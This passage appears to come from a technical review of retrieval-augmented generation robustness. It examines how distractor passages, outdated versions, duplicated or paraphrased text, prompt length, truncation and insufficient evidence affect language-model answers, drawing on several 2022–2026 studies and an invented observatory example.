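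The contrast between random and similar passages has held up better. Falcon 3 7B lost 2.6 points with fourteen random passages in these tests, but 10.8 points with a single hard distractor in tests by Amiraz and colleagues. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 0.2 and 8.7 points respectively. The prompts differed, but both experiments used Natural Questions and counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer. *The Power of Noise* found that one distractor lowered Llama 2's score by about 14 points, but the size of that harm is less certain because Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the test only with the original restrictive settings.

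### Near-misses and old versions

Some near-misses are about a different person or thing. In an example from Cuconasu and colleagues, a search for the colour of Napoleon's horse might return a passage about the horse of his wife, Joséphine. Others describe a different event involving the same subject. One question in *The Distracting Effect* asks when *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The gold passage gives April 2005, but the search also found a passage about another English version, which the channel showed from September 2007. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.0 with all seven models. When Llama 3.2 3B received both passages, it answered September 29, 2007. A careful reader could have avoided this mistake by comparing the dates in the two passages, since the question asks for the first broadcast.

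Old versions of a document can be harder to separate from the current one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a policy whose time limit changes from 30 to 60 days. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit, so a retriever can't identify the one that applies without information about time.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this problem on a large scale. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, picked out sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model write a question with a current and an outdated answer for each. This produced 96,124 questions, of which they used 10,000 to test models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt included the current date, the date of each document's last change, and an instruction to give priority to the most recent information. A correct answer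 scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1.

Even with these instructions, adding outdated text to current text lowered performance by at least 20%, and the lowest score was −2.77%, which means slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Models did worse with only outdated text than with no retrieved text, because they usually admitted uncertainty when they had no text but gave confident wrong answers when they had an old passage. However, each answer that changes from right to wrong lowers the score by two points, so if the 20% means points on this scale, as few as 10% of answers may have changed.

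A system can avoid choosing between versions of a document by searching only the right one. Huwiler and colleagues built a system that reads the version number from the question and searches only passages with that number. With DeepSeek-R1 70B as the generator, it answered all 20 version-specific questions correctly, while plain RAG answered 11. Nine gains and no losses would be unlikely by chance (about one in 256), although the systems also differed in other ways. With Llama 3 8B, both systems scored 61.6% overall on questions about document content, possibly because that model also had to interpret the questions and prepare the index.

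More recent models still have trouble with conflicting versions. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with web search on questions about fast-changing facts (144 questions, judging by the reported percentages). GPT-5.4 did best, with 70.1% correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6%. When either of these two models answered wrongly, the team ran it again with only the gold documents. If it then answered correctly, they ran it once more with the other search results added. They classified a failure on this last run as distraction, which was the main problem for both models. Some of these cases may be ordinary variation between runs.

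Hu and colleagues also found that nearly all the distractors in earlier tests, including *HoH*, are older than the gold documents, so a model can succeed by always choosing the newest document. The poor results in *HoH* are more striking because the prompt was practically an instruction to do this.

For their own controlled test, Hu and colleagues added distractors that are often newer than the gold document. Some answer a slightly different question, for example about the United States instead of the whole world. Others come from unreliable sources that republish an old claim under a new date or invent a new one. They report that tests with mostly outdated distractors substantially underestimate the difficulty. In the observatory example, a 2026 page naming the director of the visitor centre would be the newest passage but would still give the wrong answer.

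### When a date or version label decides the answer

Suppose one passage says "Ines Calder is director of the Velmora Observatory" and another says "Tomas Reeve is director of the Velmora Observatory", with no dates or other clues. No reader could tell which was true in 2025. A guess would be right half the time, and the best reply would give both names or say the sources conflict. If the passages also say that Calder started in March 2024 and Reeve in March 2017, a reader can infer that Calder replaced Reeve, assuming the observatory has one director at a time.

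Tests of near-misses need to separate answerable questions from those whose passages nobody could tell apart. If 30% of the questions in a test come with two indistinguishable passages, a perfect reader who must always name one answer would average only 85%, because they would have to guess on those questions. Experimenters can find such questions by asking someone who doesn't know the answer to choose from the prompt alone. If that person can't choose, an abstention should count as correct. A model that does much better than chance on these questions must be using something other than the text of the passages, such as the order they appear in or what it learned in training.

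The question also needs a date. Park and Lee give the example "How many countries are a part of OPEC?", for which the search returned one passage giving 14 as of May 2017 and another giving 15 as of June 2018. The model gave the more recent figure, 15, which was counted as wrong because the reference answer was 14, even though the question doesn't specify a year. Answer keys also go out of date. Hu and colleagues traced 86% of the annotation errors in their questions to answers that had since changed or source pages that no longer supported them.

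The most useful date label gives the period or version to which the text applies. A last-modified date shows when someone edited the page, so correcting a spelling mistake on the 2021 staff page could make it look newer than the 2025 one. A publication date can also mislead, because a policy published in November may not take effect until January. Answering a question about 2021 requires the version that applied then.

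That label also has to reach the generator. If a manual gives its version number only on the title page, splitting the document leaves most passages without it. The system built by Huwiler and colleagues extracts the version from the first pages and stores it with every passage. Tables can lose their labels in the same way. If the observatory's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 each give the year only in the heading above a row of visitor numbers, splitting the reports below the heading leaves both rows without a year.

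## Do repeated passages count as extra evidence?

Unlike near-misses, repeated passages add no new information, but they can still change the answer. They take up places in the top-k, and the model may treat a claim that appears three times as better supported than one that appears once.

The loss of places is easy to calculate. If three of five passages are copies of one another, the model gets only three distinct passages. If every passage in a store has c further copies that score just below it, then

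distinct passages in the top k = k / (c + 1), rounded up

With k = 5 and two further copies of everything, the model gets two distinct passages.

The harm from repeated passages depends on how many facts the question needs. To name the director of the Velmora Observatory in 2025, the model needs only passage A, which names Ines Calder, and its repeat, passage C, is a useful backup. But to work out how old the main telescope was when Calder became director, the model needs both A and passage E, which dates the telescope to 1931. E ranks last of the five retrieved passages, so one more copy of A ranked above it would push it out of the set.

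### Repeats that push out other evidence

In *AdaGATE*, a course project at New York University, Guo, Wang and Wang (2026) measured this kind of loss on 200 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs two Wikipedia paragraphs. The paper mainly presents a new passage-selection method but also tests plain RAG. The team added paraphrased or partly overlapping versions of the gold passages to the index, which grew from 10,919 passages to about 19,854. The index covered 1,000 questions, so each gained about nine such versions. An embedding retriever then returned the top three passages, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer.

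The accuracy of basic RAG fell from 58.5% to 47.5%, a net loss of 22 correct answers out of 200. Guo and colleagues report no significance test, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A net loss of 22 would be significant under the earlier rule for gains and losses unless more than about 125 answers had changed between correct and incorrect.

Precision, the share of retrieved articles that were gold, rose from 0.56 to 0.86, but recall, the share of gold articles that the search retrieved, fell from 0.67 to 0.50. The problem was therefore that the search often found one of the two necessary articles several times and missed the other. For example, one question asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. If three versions of the Derrickson passage fill the prompt, the model has no evidence about Wood. The formula above predicts roughly this result. Nine extra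 versions split between two gold passages give each passage four or five, so with k = 3 the search retrieves only one of the two distinct passages required.

A larger prompt seems to prevent the loss. The team also tested Adaptive-k, which chooses the number of passages by finding the largest drop in the scores. It gave the model an average of 8.6 passages before the change and 14.1 after, and accuracy rose from 69.0% to 72.5%. That gain is only seven answers and could easily be chance, but there is no sign of an 11-point loss. Adaptive-k did use about 40% more input tokens.

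The team's own method, which penalizes passages that resemble those already chosen, lost less accuracy than basic RAG. It fell from 63.0% to 59.5% with one round of extra searching and from 64.5% to 59.5% with up to three. The paper instead emphasizes that the F1 score for the retrieved articles rose from about 62% to 71%, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Precision rose because the index now contained many more gold passages to find, while recall fell from about 0.74 to 0.67.

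The retriever had three places to fill, so every extra version it returned displaced another passage. An 11-point loss in this design therefore doesn't show that repetition confuses the generator. Adding copies of a gold passage directly to the prompt displaces nothing, so any change in the answer must come from how the model handles the longer, more repetitive text.

### Copies with nothing to displace

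Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) used this second design in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. Their questions came from FictionalQA, a dataset about 100 invented events, each with 15 documents in five genres: news, social media, corporate writing, encyclopedia pages and blogs. Because the events are invented, a model can't answer from its training data. Without documents, the four models tested, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered only 2% to 4% of the questions correctly.

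The team merged questions about the same fact and had GPT-4o check whether it could answer each one from a given document alone. They then kept the 1,900 questions with at least one suitable document in every genre. For each question they picked one document as the starting point and gave the model one to five documents, in three versions:

- verbatim copies of the starting document
- paraphrases of it by another language model
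- the starting document plus documents from other genres, each containing enough to answer the question.

A language model judged the answers. The percentages of correct answers with one document and with five were:

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
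| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

Repeating a document made almost no difference. The smallest model gained between three and four points with two or three copies, but the gain disappeared with more copies. The 3-billion-parameter model scored about three points lower with five copies than with one document. Ross and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier test, CUE-R, in which duplicating a passage left accuracy unchanged but altered which passages the model attributed its answer to.

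Documents from other genres helped every model, and each added document helped a little more. The gain fell with model size, from 24.0 points for the smallest model to 11.2 for the largest. Much larger models may therefore gain even less, but the experiment didn't include any.

The result for paraphrases is less clear than the table suggests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.6% with the original document and 66.9% with a single paraphrase. Adding four more paraphrases raised the score to 71.6%. The team checked that the paraphrases differed from one another, but to keep the answer in each, it relied on telling the paraphrasing model to preserve all the information. Some paraphrases probably blurred or dropped the relevant detail, which another then supplied. Paraphrases therefore seem to supplement each other, but not a clear original.

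### Genre, wording or one clear page?

Diverse documents may help simply because one of them states the answer outright. Ross and colleagues checked this with a stricter set of 252 questions. They removed every document that contained the answer as a phrase or had all the answer's main words close together, so "soil stabilization" would count as a match for "stabilize soil". The model then had to work out the answer from less direct wording.

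Llama 3.1 8B answered 41.7% of these questions correctly with one document, 42.9% with five copies, 47.6% with five paraphrases and 64.7% with five genres. Diverse documents helped more than before, so exact phrasing can't be the whole explanation.

Ross and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from diversity of genre. Their design doesn't establish this, because a document from another genre is also an independently written account of the same event. It may explain the fact more clearly, mention a helpful detail or place the fact more prominently. Five news reports by different writers might do the same. A direct test would compare five documents from one genre with five from different genres. The dataset has about five news reports per event, so this test may be possible for some questions.

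The paraphrases give some support to the idea that new wording matters by itself. On the stricter set, accuracy rose from 34.7% with one paraphrase to 47.6% with five, although all five came from the same document and kept roughly the same content. Ross and colleagues report no significance test for this rise because they compared the sets of paraphrases with the original document, copies and documents from other genres, but not with a single paraphrase. Still, a rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

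A third possibility is that most of the gain comes from one especially clear document. Given a single document, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6% of questions correctly when it was an encyclopedia page and 61.9% when it was a social media post. The five-genre set always includes an encyclopedia page, but the starting document was one only about a fifth of the time.

| Model | Average single document | Encyclopedia page alone | Five genres |
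|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2 | 70.1 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 82.4 | 80.1 |

For Gemma, one encyclopedia page did as well as five documents. In the other models, replacing the average document with an encyclopedia page would account for most of the gain. The comparison is rough because the middle column comes from about 550 questions in a larger set, which includes questions without documents in every genre. But it suggests that finding one clear source may help more than collecting many different ones. A retriever can't always identify that source, which would still be a good reason to return several.

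### Repetition against a trusted source

None of the documents in that experiment contradicted one another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested what happens when they do. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about the same fictional person, organization, building or other subject. The tables differed in only one fact, such as the date of birth of a woman called Sarah Kim. The model had to choose between the two answers, and the team recorded the probability of each choice. The dataset contained 7,440 such pairs, and the team tested the tables in both orders to allow for position effects.

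They measured how much the choice depended on the named source:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to the first date of birth when neither table has a source. If that probability rises to 60% when the first table comes from a civil registry and the second from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Most models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

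The team then gave the social media side more support, in three ways, and measured how far the preference moved on average across the models:

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, with a separate identical table for each | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

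A second user who reports the same fact adds evidence, at least if neither user copied the other, but a second copy from the same user does not. Yet showing the models one user's table twice had almost as much effect as adding a second user with a separate table, while naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. In both settings with a repeated table, all 13 models ended up favouring the social media answer over the government one.

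This reversal is less dramatic than it sounds because some of the original preferences were weak. Gemma 3 4B favoured government over social media by only 3.4 points, and repetition moved its choice by about 33 points. But repetition also overturned the model's larger, 29.6-point preference for a government table over one with no source.

Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues reduced it further by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated, and combining this with a prompt about credibility. Together, these cut the shift caused by repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when government and social media sources conflicted.

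In the repetition tests, models could not abstain or write out their reasoning. A separate test, with two conflicting tables and no repetition, included the option "Can't be answered". Llama 3.1 8B gave this option a probability of less than 2%, even when neither table had a source and nothing else could settle the question. The 70-billion-parameter version gave it about 44%. Forcing a choice may therefore exaggerate the practical effect of repetition for some models, but it probably makes little difference for others.

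### Paraphrases against the model's own answer

In practice, repeated passages are often reworded, and a model may already have an answer from its training. Naphade (2026) examined both conditions in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* using GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" Web searches for each side of each question produced 15,058 documents in total, and the model received one relevant paragraph from each.

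With all the paragraphs for a question, about nine on average and fairly evenly divided, between 10% and 22% of the closed-book answers flipped. Naphade then used up to ten paragraphs that all opposed the closed-book answer. In one version they came from different documents, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document. The results came from a random sample of 200 questions:

| Model | Flips, different documents | Flips, paraphrases | Average number needed, different documents | Average number needed, paraphrases |
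|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers in total than different documents did, although different documents flipped answers faster when they succeeded. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it repeatedly, and concludes that the models wrongly treat repetition as consensus.

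The evidence that paraphrases have a stronger effect than independent documents is fairly weak. The smallest difference, for Qwen3, is about 13 questions. Chance could produce this if more than about 43 questions responded differently to the two kinds of evidence. The two versions may also have contained different amounts of text. GroupQA has fewer than five paragraphs per side on average, so many questions would run out of different documents, while a language model can write any number of paraphrases. The paper's appendix makes a weaker claim than the main text, describing paraphrases as "often matching or approaching" the effect of distinct evidence. Even this weaker result would be a problem, because nine rewordings of one document should count for far less than nine separate sources.

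There is some justification for a model counting the paraphrases as separate evidence, though. Naphade removed web addresses and dates, so the model couldn't use them to check whether ten similar paragraphs came from one source or ten. That justification doesn't apply to the models tested by Schuster and colleagues, because the same username appeared above both copies.

A changed answer isn't necessarily an error in GroupQA either, because the questions are contested and a designer may want a model to change its answer when given evidence against it.

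### Why repetition matters only sometimes

A reader that treated copies as independent sources would become too confident but would often still give the right answer. Suppose there are two equally likely directors and each independent source is right 80% of the time. One source for Calder makes the odds 4 to 1 in her favour, and five copies of that source should leave them at 4 to 1. If the reader counts each copy as a new source, the odds become 1,024 to 1, but its answer is still Calder.

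Suppose one source names Calder and another, which appears twice, names Tomas Reeve. The correct odds are even, but a reader who counts the copy as a separate source gets odds of 4 to 1 for Reeve, which changes the answer.

This explains how the experiments can all be right. If one answer leads another by m, measured in the token scores from which the model chooses its words, and each repeat adds r to the score of the trailing answer, then n repeats change the answer when

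n × r > m

The tests by Ross and colleagues included no prepared rival answer. If the model had already found the correct answer, further copies could only increase that answer's lead. If it had misread the document or failed to find the answer, a copy was just as difficult, while a separately written document gave it another chance. Schuster and colleagues made the two answers equally plausible, so one answer's lead over the other came mainly from the source label, and a single copy could outweigh that lead. In GroupQA, the lead came from the model's training.

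The formula also fits another GroupQA result. When Naphade began with one paragraph on each side of the question, models needed more added evidence to change their answers, and repetition had less effect. The paragraph supporting the model's original answer presumably increased that answer's lead. In this setup, different documents had more effect than paraphrases on Llama 3.1 70B, as one would hope, but paraphrases were still sometimes stronger in some smaller models. Later repeats also added less than earlier ones, so r isn't constant, and a large enough lead might remain however many copies are added.

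The three experiments don't fully test this explanation. They used different models, questions and formats, and none compared contested and uncontested versions of the same question. An experimenter could make that comparison by adding copies of passage A to a prompt with and without the outdated passage B, then doing the same with copies of B.

In a real document store, the wrong answer may well appear more often. Reeve was director for seven years, long enough for many reports, newsletters and archived pages to name him, while Calder's appointment is recent. A search might return three old pages and one new one. Removing verbatim duplicates wouldn't help much if each old page had its own wording. Merging all passages that agree would also discard real corroboration, such as a staff page and an independent newspaper report that both name Calder.

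## What happens when the evidence is longer or cut short?

Retrieving more passages (a larger k) can make room for evidence that repeated passages would otherwise push out. It makes the prompt more likely to contain the gold passage, but it also adds distractors, separate documents and text. A test that only raises k, such as the one behind retrieval size robustness, can't separate the effects of these four changes.

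Let G be the share of questions whose prompt contains the gold passage, a the accuracy on those questions and b the accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = G · a + (1 − G) · b

Suppose that going from 5 to 20 passages raises G from 70% to 80%, while b stays at 10%. If a is 80% with five passages, overall accuracy is 59%. With twenty passages it stays above 59% unless a falls below about 71%, so the longer prompt can improve overall accuracy even if it makes the model clearly worse at reading the passages. If the retriever is so good that G rises only from 95% to 96%, lowering a by less than one percentage point cancels the gain.

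### Length without distractors

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They put the facts of a short problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the gap with up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens, first essays and then blank spaces. In the strictest version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

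They also checked whether the models could still find the facts and the question by asking the models to copy both word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

Accuracy fell even when the gap was masked. The table gives the accuracy in percent with no gap and the change in points with a masked gap of 3,750 or 30,000 tokens:

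| Task | Llama, no gap | 3,750 | 30,000 | Mistral 7B, no gap | 3,750 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | −11.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | −1.7 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | −11.3 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | −5.5 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.3 | −7.9 |

The smaller gap is the more relevant one for most RAG systems, since 3,750 tokens is about seven passages of 512 tokens.

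"Length alone" seems to cover two separate effects. Masking leaves the model with the same visible text as the short prompt, so the only difference is that the facts are further from the question. In another test, Du and colleagues put the blanks before the facts, which kept the facts next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, which distance can't explain. More likely, the thousands of blank tokens took some of the model's attention, though the experiment didn't measure this.

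Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 0 to 7 points across the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths. A Claude Sonnet model was the exception, falling from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple choice. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was probably refusing to answer or replying in a form that the scoring didn't recognize.

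These results may overstate the effect of length on ordinary RAG questions. All four tasks require calculation, reasoning or programming, whereas naming the director of an observatory is closer to copying out a fact, which the models could still do. The tested models are also old, so the size of the weakness in current models is uncertain. It hasn't disappeared, since MiMo-v2-Flash failed most maths problems placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of filler.

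### More documents in the same length

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the prompt length fixed. They used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue. Each question comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two to four are needed to answer it and the rest are distractors on related topics. They removed distractors in steps, leaving 15, 10 and 8 paragraphs, and finally only the supporting ones. At each step, they extended the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia articles to restore the original length and keep the supporting facts in about the same places.

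Scores were mostly 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents. The difference was clearest in the larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, while Qwen2 scored about the same regardless of the number of documents. Levy and colleagues conclude that handling several documents is a separate difficulty from handling a long prompt.

But when the team replaced the related distractors with random Wikipedia paragraphs, the larger models did better as the number of documents rose. If the number itself were the problem, random paragraphs should have hurt too. This suggests that, at a fixed length, related distractors do more harm than the number of documents does. Removing a related distractor made room for more text from the other articles, which may be less confusing than a paragraph that a search picked for its resemblance to the question. Adding a random paragraph replaced some of that article text with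 something easier to ignore.

Levy and colleagues also gave the models only the supporting paragraphs, without lengthening them, and the models did much better than with any of the long prompts. This change removes both length and distraction, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### What a cut can remove

Suppose the staff page of the Velmora Observatory has a longer sentence: "The director of the Velmora Observatory is Ines Calder, who took office in March 2024, except that Hana Brandt is acting director until July 2025." Someone asks, "Who is in charge of the observatory in May 2025?" The answer is Hana Brandt. A cut has very different effects depending on where it falls:

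| Text that remains | What the cut removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The director of the Velmora Observatory is Ines Calder, who took office in March 2024" | The exception | A complete sentence that supports the wrong answer |
| "The director of the Velmora Observatory is Ines Calder" | The exception and the date | A name with no date to compare with that of Tomas Reeve, the former director |
| "The director of the Velmora Observatory is" | The answer as well | An obvious gap |

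An exception lost to truncation is the hardest omission to notice. The question is about a person at a certain time, so a careful reader can check whether the text gives a name and a date. But nothing in the question indicates that the text once contained an exception, and the remaining text is grammatical and seems to answer the question.

An older experiment supports this. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested three fact-checking models that judge whether evidence supports a claim. They deleted optional words and clauses from the evidence, keeping it grammatical, and asked people whether enough remained to judge the claim. When people said it did not, the models detected the gap in 63% of cases where a date was missing, but only 21% where an adverbial modifier was missing. Missing subordinate clauses, which include many conditions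 and exceptions, were the second hardest to detect.

In one example from Atanasova and colleagues, the claim is that a man "heavily revised" a screenplay, and the deleted word is "heavily". They chose the cases partly by whether the models agreed with each other, and the models were small and trained for one task. The percentages are therefore not estimates for a current RAG system, though the reason for the difference probably still applies.

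### Three places where text gets cut

Text can first go missing when a document is split into passages. If the split falls after "March 2024", the next passage begins with "except that Hana Brandt is acting director until July 2025". This passage doesn't mention the observatory, so it may score too low to be retrieved, while the first passage scores well and leads to the wrong answer.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) measured this kind of loss with 500 SQuAD questions. The system split 20,958 paragraphs into non-overlapping pieces and discarded those shorter than 20 tokens. With 80-token pieces, 23 of the 500 answers disappeared before any search. The loss fell to 14 answers with 100-token pieces, 9 with 120 and 3 with 140.

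The discarding rule probably caused part of this loss. A paragraph of 90 tokens becomes one piece of 80 and one of 10, and the rule deletes the second. With a limit of 140, the same paragraph stays whole. The check also covered only the answer itself, so it would miss cases where a piece kept the name but lost its date or an exception.

Packing can then remove text, and a good retriever can't prevent this, as Bala's results showed. The loss depends on how tight the token budget is. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (*Sufficient Context*, 2024) cut the evidence for three question sets to its first 2,000, 6,000 or 10,000 tokens, then had a language model judge whether what remained was enough to answer the question. The share of questions with enough evidence rose modestly between 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and hardly at all after that. This is unsurprising for HotpotQA, where they retrieved only five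 short passages per question, which would rarely fill 6,000 tokens.

The last cut happens when the prompt exceeds the model's input limit. It removes text from the end of the prompt or, in some set-ups, from the beginning. If the question comes after the passages, a cut at the end can remove the question while leaving all the evidence in place.

### Did more passages overload the model or cut off the question?

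Muthyam's main result may be an example of this last problem. The experiment used k from 2 to 5 and the four passage sizes, with FLAN-T5-base, a small model, as the generator. Averaged over passage sizes, retrieval improved steadily as k rose, but answers became worse after k = 3:

| k | Gold evidence in prompt | Exact match | Exact match ÷ gold evidence | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
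| 2 | 0.699 | 0.455 | 0.65 | 242 |
| 3 | 0.749 | 0.481 | 0.64 | 341 |
| 4 | 0.778 | 0.408 | 0.52 | 425 |
| 5 | 0.796 | 0.367 | 0.46 | 470 |

The fourth column is a rough estimate of a in the formula above, assuming the model almost never gives the right answer when the prompt doesn't contain it. The estimate falls from 64% at k = 3 to 46% at k = 5.

Muthyam mainly attributes the fall to overload, meaning that extra passages dilute the model's attention or compete with the gold passage, but mentions truncation as another possibility. Truncation is quite likely because the packed passages could take up about 452 tokens of the generator's 512-token limit, leaving about 60 for the question and instructions, which came after the passages.

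The two limits may also use different units. Muthyam cut the passages with GPT-2's tokenizer, but FLAN-T5's own tokenizer usually splits English text into somewhat more tokens. If the packing budget was in GPT-2 tokens and FLAN-T5 needed 13% more for the same text, 452 tokens would become 511, leaving no room for the question. Without the question, a model can match the reference answer only by luck. If the model otherwise performed as well as it did at k = 3, losing the question in about 28% of prompts would account for the whole drop at k = 5.

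The results for individual settings are a better test. Overload should grow with the number of passages, while truncation should appear only when the passages nearly fill the available space. The table lists settings by the number of tokens they would need if every passage were full length. In runs marked "noise", each passage had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one.

| Passage size and k | Tokens needed | Gold evidence in prompt | Exact match | Exact match ÷ gold evidence |
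|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, k = 2 (noise) | 160 | 0.502 | 0.324 | 0.65 |
| 140, k = 2 (noise) | 280 | 0.608 | 0.394 | 0.65 |
| 120, k = 3 | 360 | 0.766 | 0.496 | 0.65 |
| 80, k = 5 (noise) | 400 | 0.630 | 0.394 | 0.63 |
| 140, k = 4 | 560 | 0.812 | 0.260 | 0.32 |
| 120, k = 5 | 600 | 0.818 | 0.196 | 0.24 |
| 140, k = 5 | 700 | 0.804 | 0.454 | 0.56 |

In the four settings that fit within 452 tokens, the ratio is between 0.63 and 0.65, whether the model received two passages or five. In the three that don't fit, it is between 0.24 and 0.56. Five short passages caused almost no loss, so a limit on length explains the sudden drop much better than the number of passages does.

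In the last row, where passages are 140 tokens long, the system answered 97 more questions correctly with k = 5 than with k = 4, although it had more text to pack. Overload doesn't easily explain this. Truncation could, if the packing program sometimes chose passages that left more room for the question. The gold evidence hints at this because it fell slightly, from 0.812 to 0.804, which couldn't happen if the program had just added a fifth passage to the same four. But the paper doesn't describe the packing rule in enough detail to confirm it.

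The claim that truncation caused most of the fall is therefore an inference from the published numbers, and some overload may also have occurred. Muthyam could settle this by counting how many prompts reached FLAN-T5 without a complete question. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence that extra passages overload a generator, and even weaker evidence about models with input limits hundreds of times larger.

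The noise runs show the effect of missing gold evidence more clearly. Average exact match was 0.421 with 10% of passages replaced at random, 0.373 with 20% and 0.339 with 30%. Dividing each score by the share of prompts with gold evidence gives 0.63, 0.62 and 0.63. So nearly all the damage came from losing gold passages, and the random replacements themselves did little harm.

### When is the evidence sufficient?

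Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one. A context is insufficient if its evidence is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

By this definition, the old staff page that names Tomas Reeve is sufficient evidence by itself, and so is the sentence about Ines Calder without its exception. A model that checks for sufficiency would answer in both cases and be wrong. The two undated statements, one naming Calder as director and the other naming Reeve, would together be insufficient.

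Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the questions in large sets had sufficient evidence. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It labeled 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions they sampled as having insufficient evidence, although each came with its usual 20 paragraphs.

The models abstained less often with retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, because retrieval makes more questions answerable. Gemini probably also interpreted the instructions as forbidding an answer without a text, which would help explain its 100%. More worryingly, the models often gave wrong answers when the judge found the evidence insufficient.

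Depending on the model and question set, 35% to 62% of replies to questions with insufficient evidence were still correct. The models had learned many of these answers in training, and a guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases, the text supplied one fact and the model had learned the other. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages identify this as a video game and say that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. A system that refused whenever the evidence was incomplete would lose these correct answers.

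### Do models notice what is missing?

Newer tests include an explicit instruction to abstain, but their results differ widely. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The models answered at most 3% of the questions when all five passages were distractors. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested twelve models with up to 32 billion parameters, which answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence.

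The most likely reason for the gap is that Setiawan removed all the gold evidence, while many of Chen's cases kept part of it. In one of Chen's examples, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. The sufficient version has one passage that names Bong Joon-ho as director and another that gives his year of birth. In the insufficient version, the second passage is missing or replaced by another about the film. The remaining text is relevant and contains half of what the model needs. Setiawan also made the models fill in a form with a separate field for whether to answer or abstain, which may have made them more likely to abstain. No experiment has separated these two explanations.

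Some of the answers that Chen and colleagues counted may have been correct, because a model could have learned Bong's year of birth in training. Giving that year would still violate the instruction, but it would be less harmful than inventing a date.

A low answer rate alone doesn't show that a model recognizes missing evidence, because the model may also abstain when the evidence is complete. The table gives results for six of the twelve models. The last column is the percentage of cases answered when the evidence was sufficient minus the percentage answered when it was insufficient. A model that ignored the evidence would score 0.

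| Model | Insufficient cases answered | Sufficient cases refused | Difference in answer rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% | 41.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% | 39.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% | 32.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 16.0% | 28.7 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% | 16.6 points |
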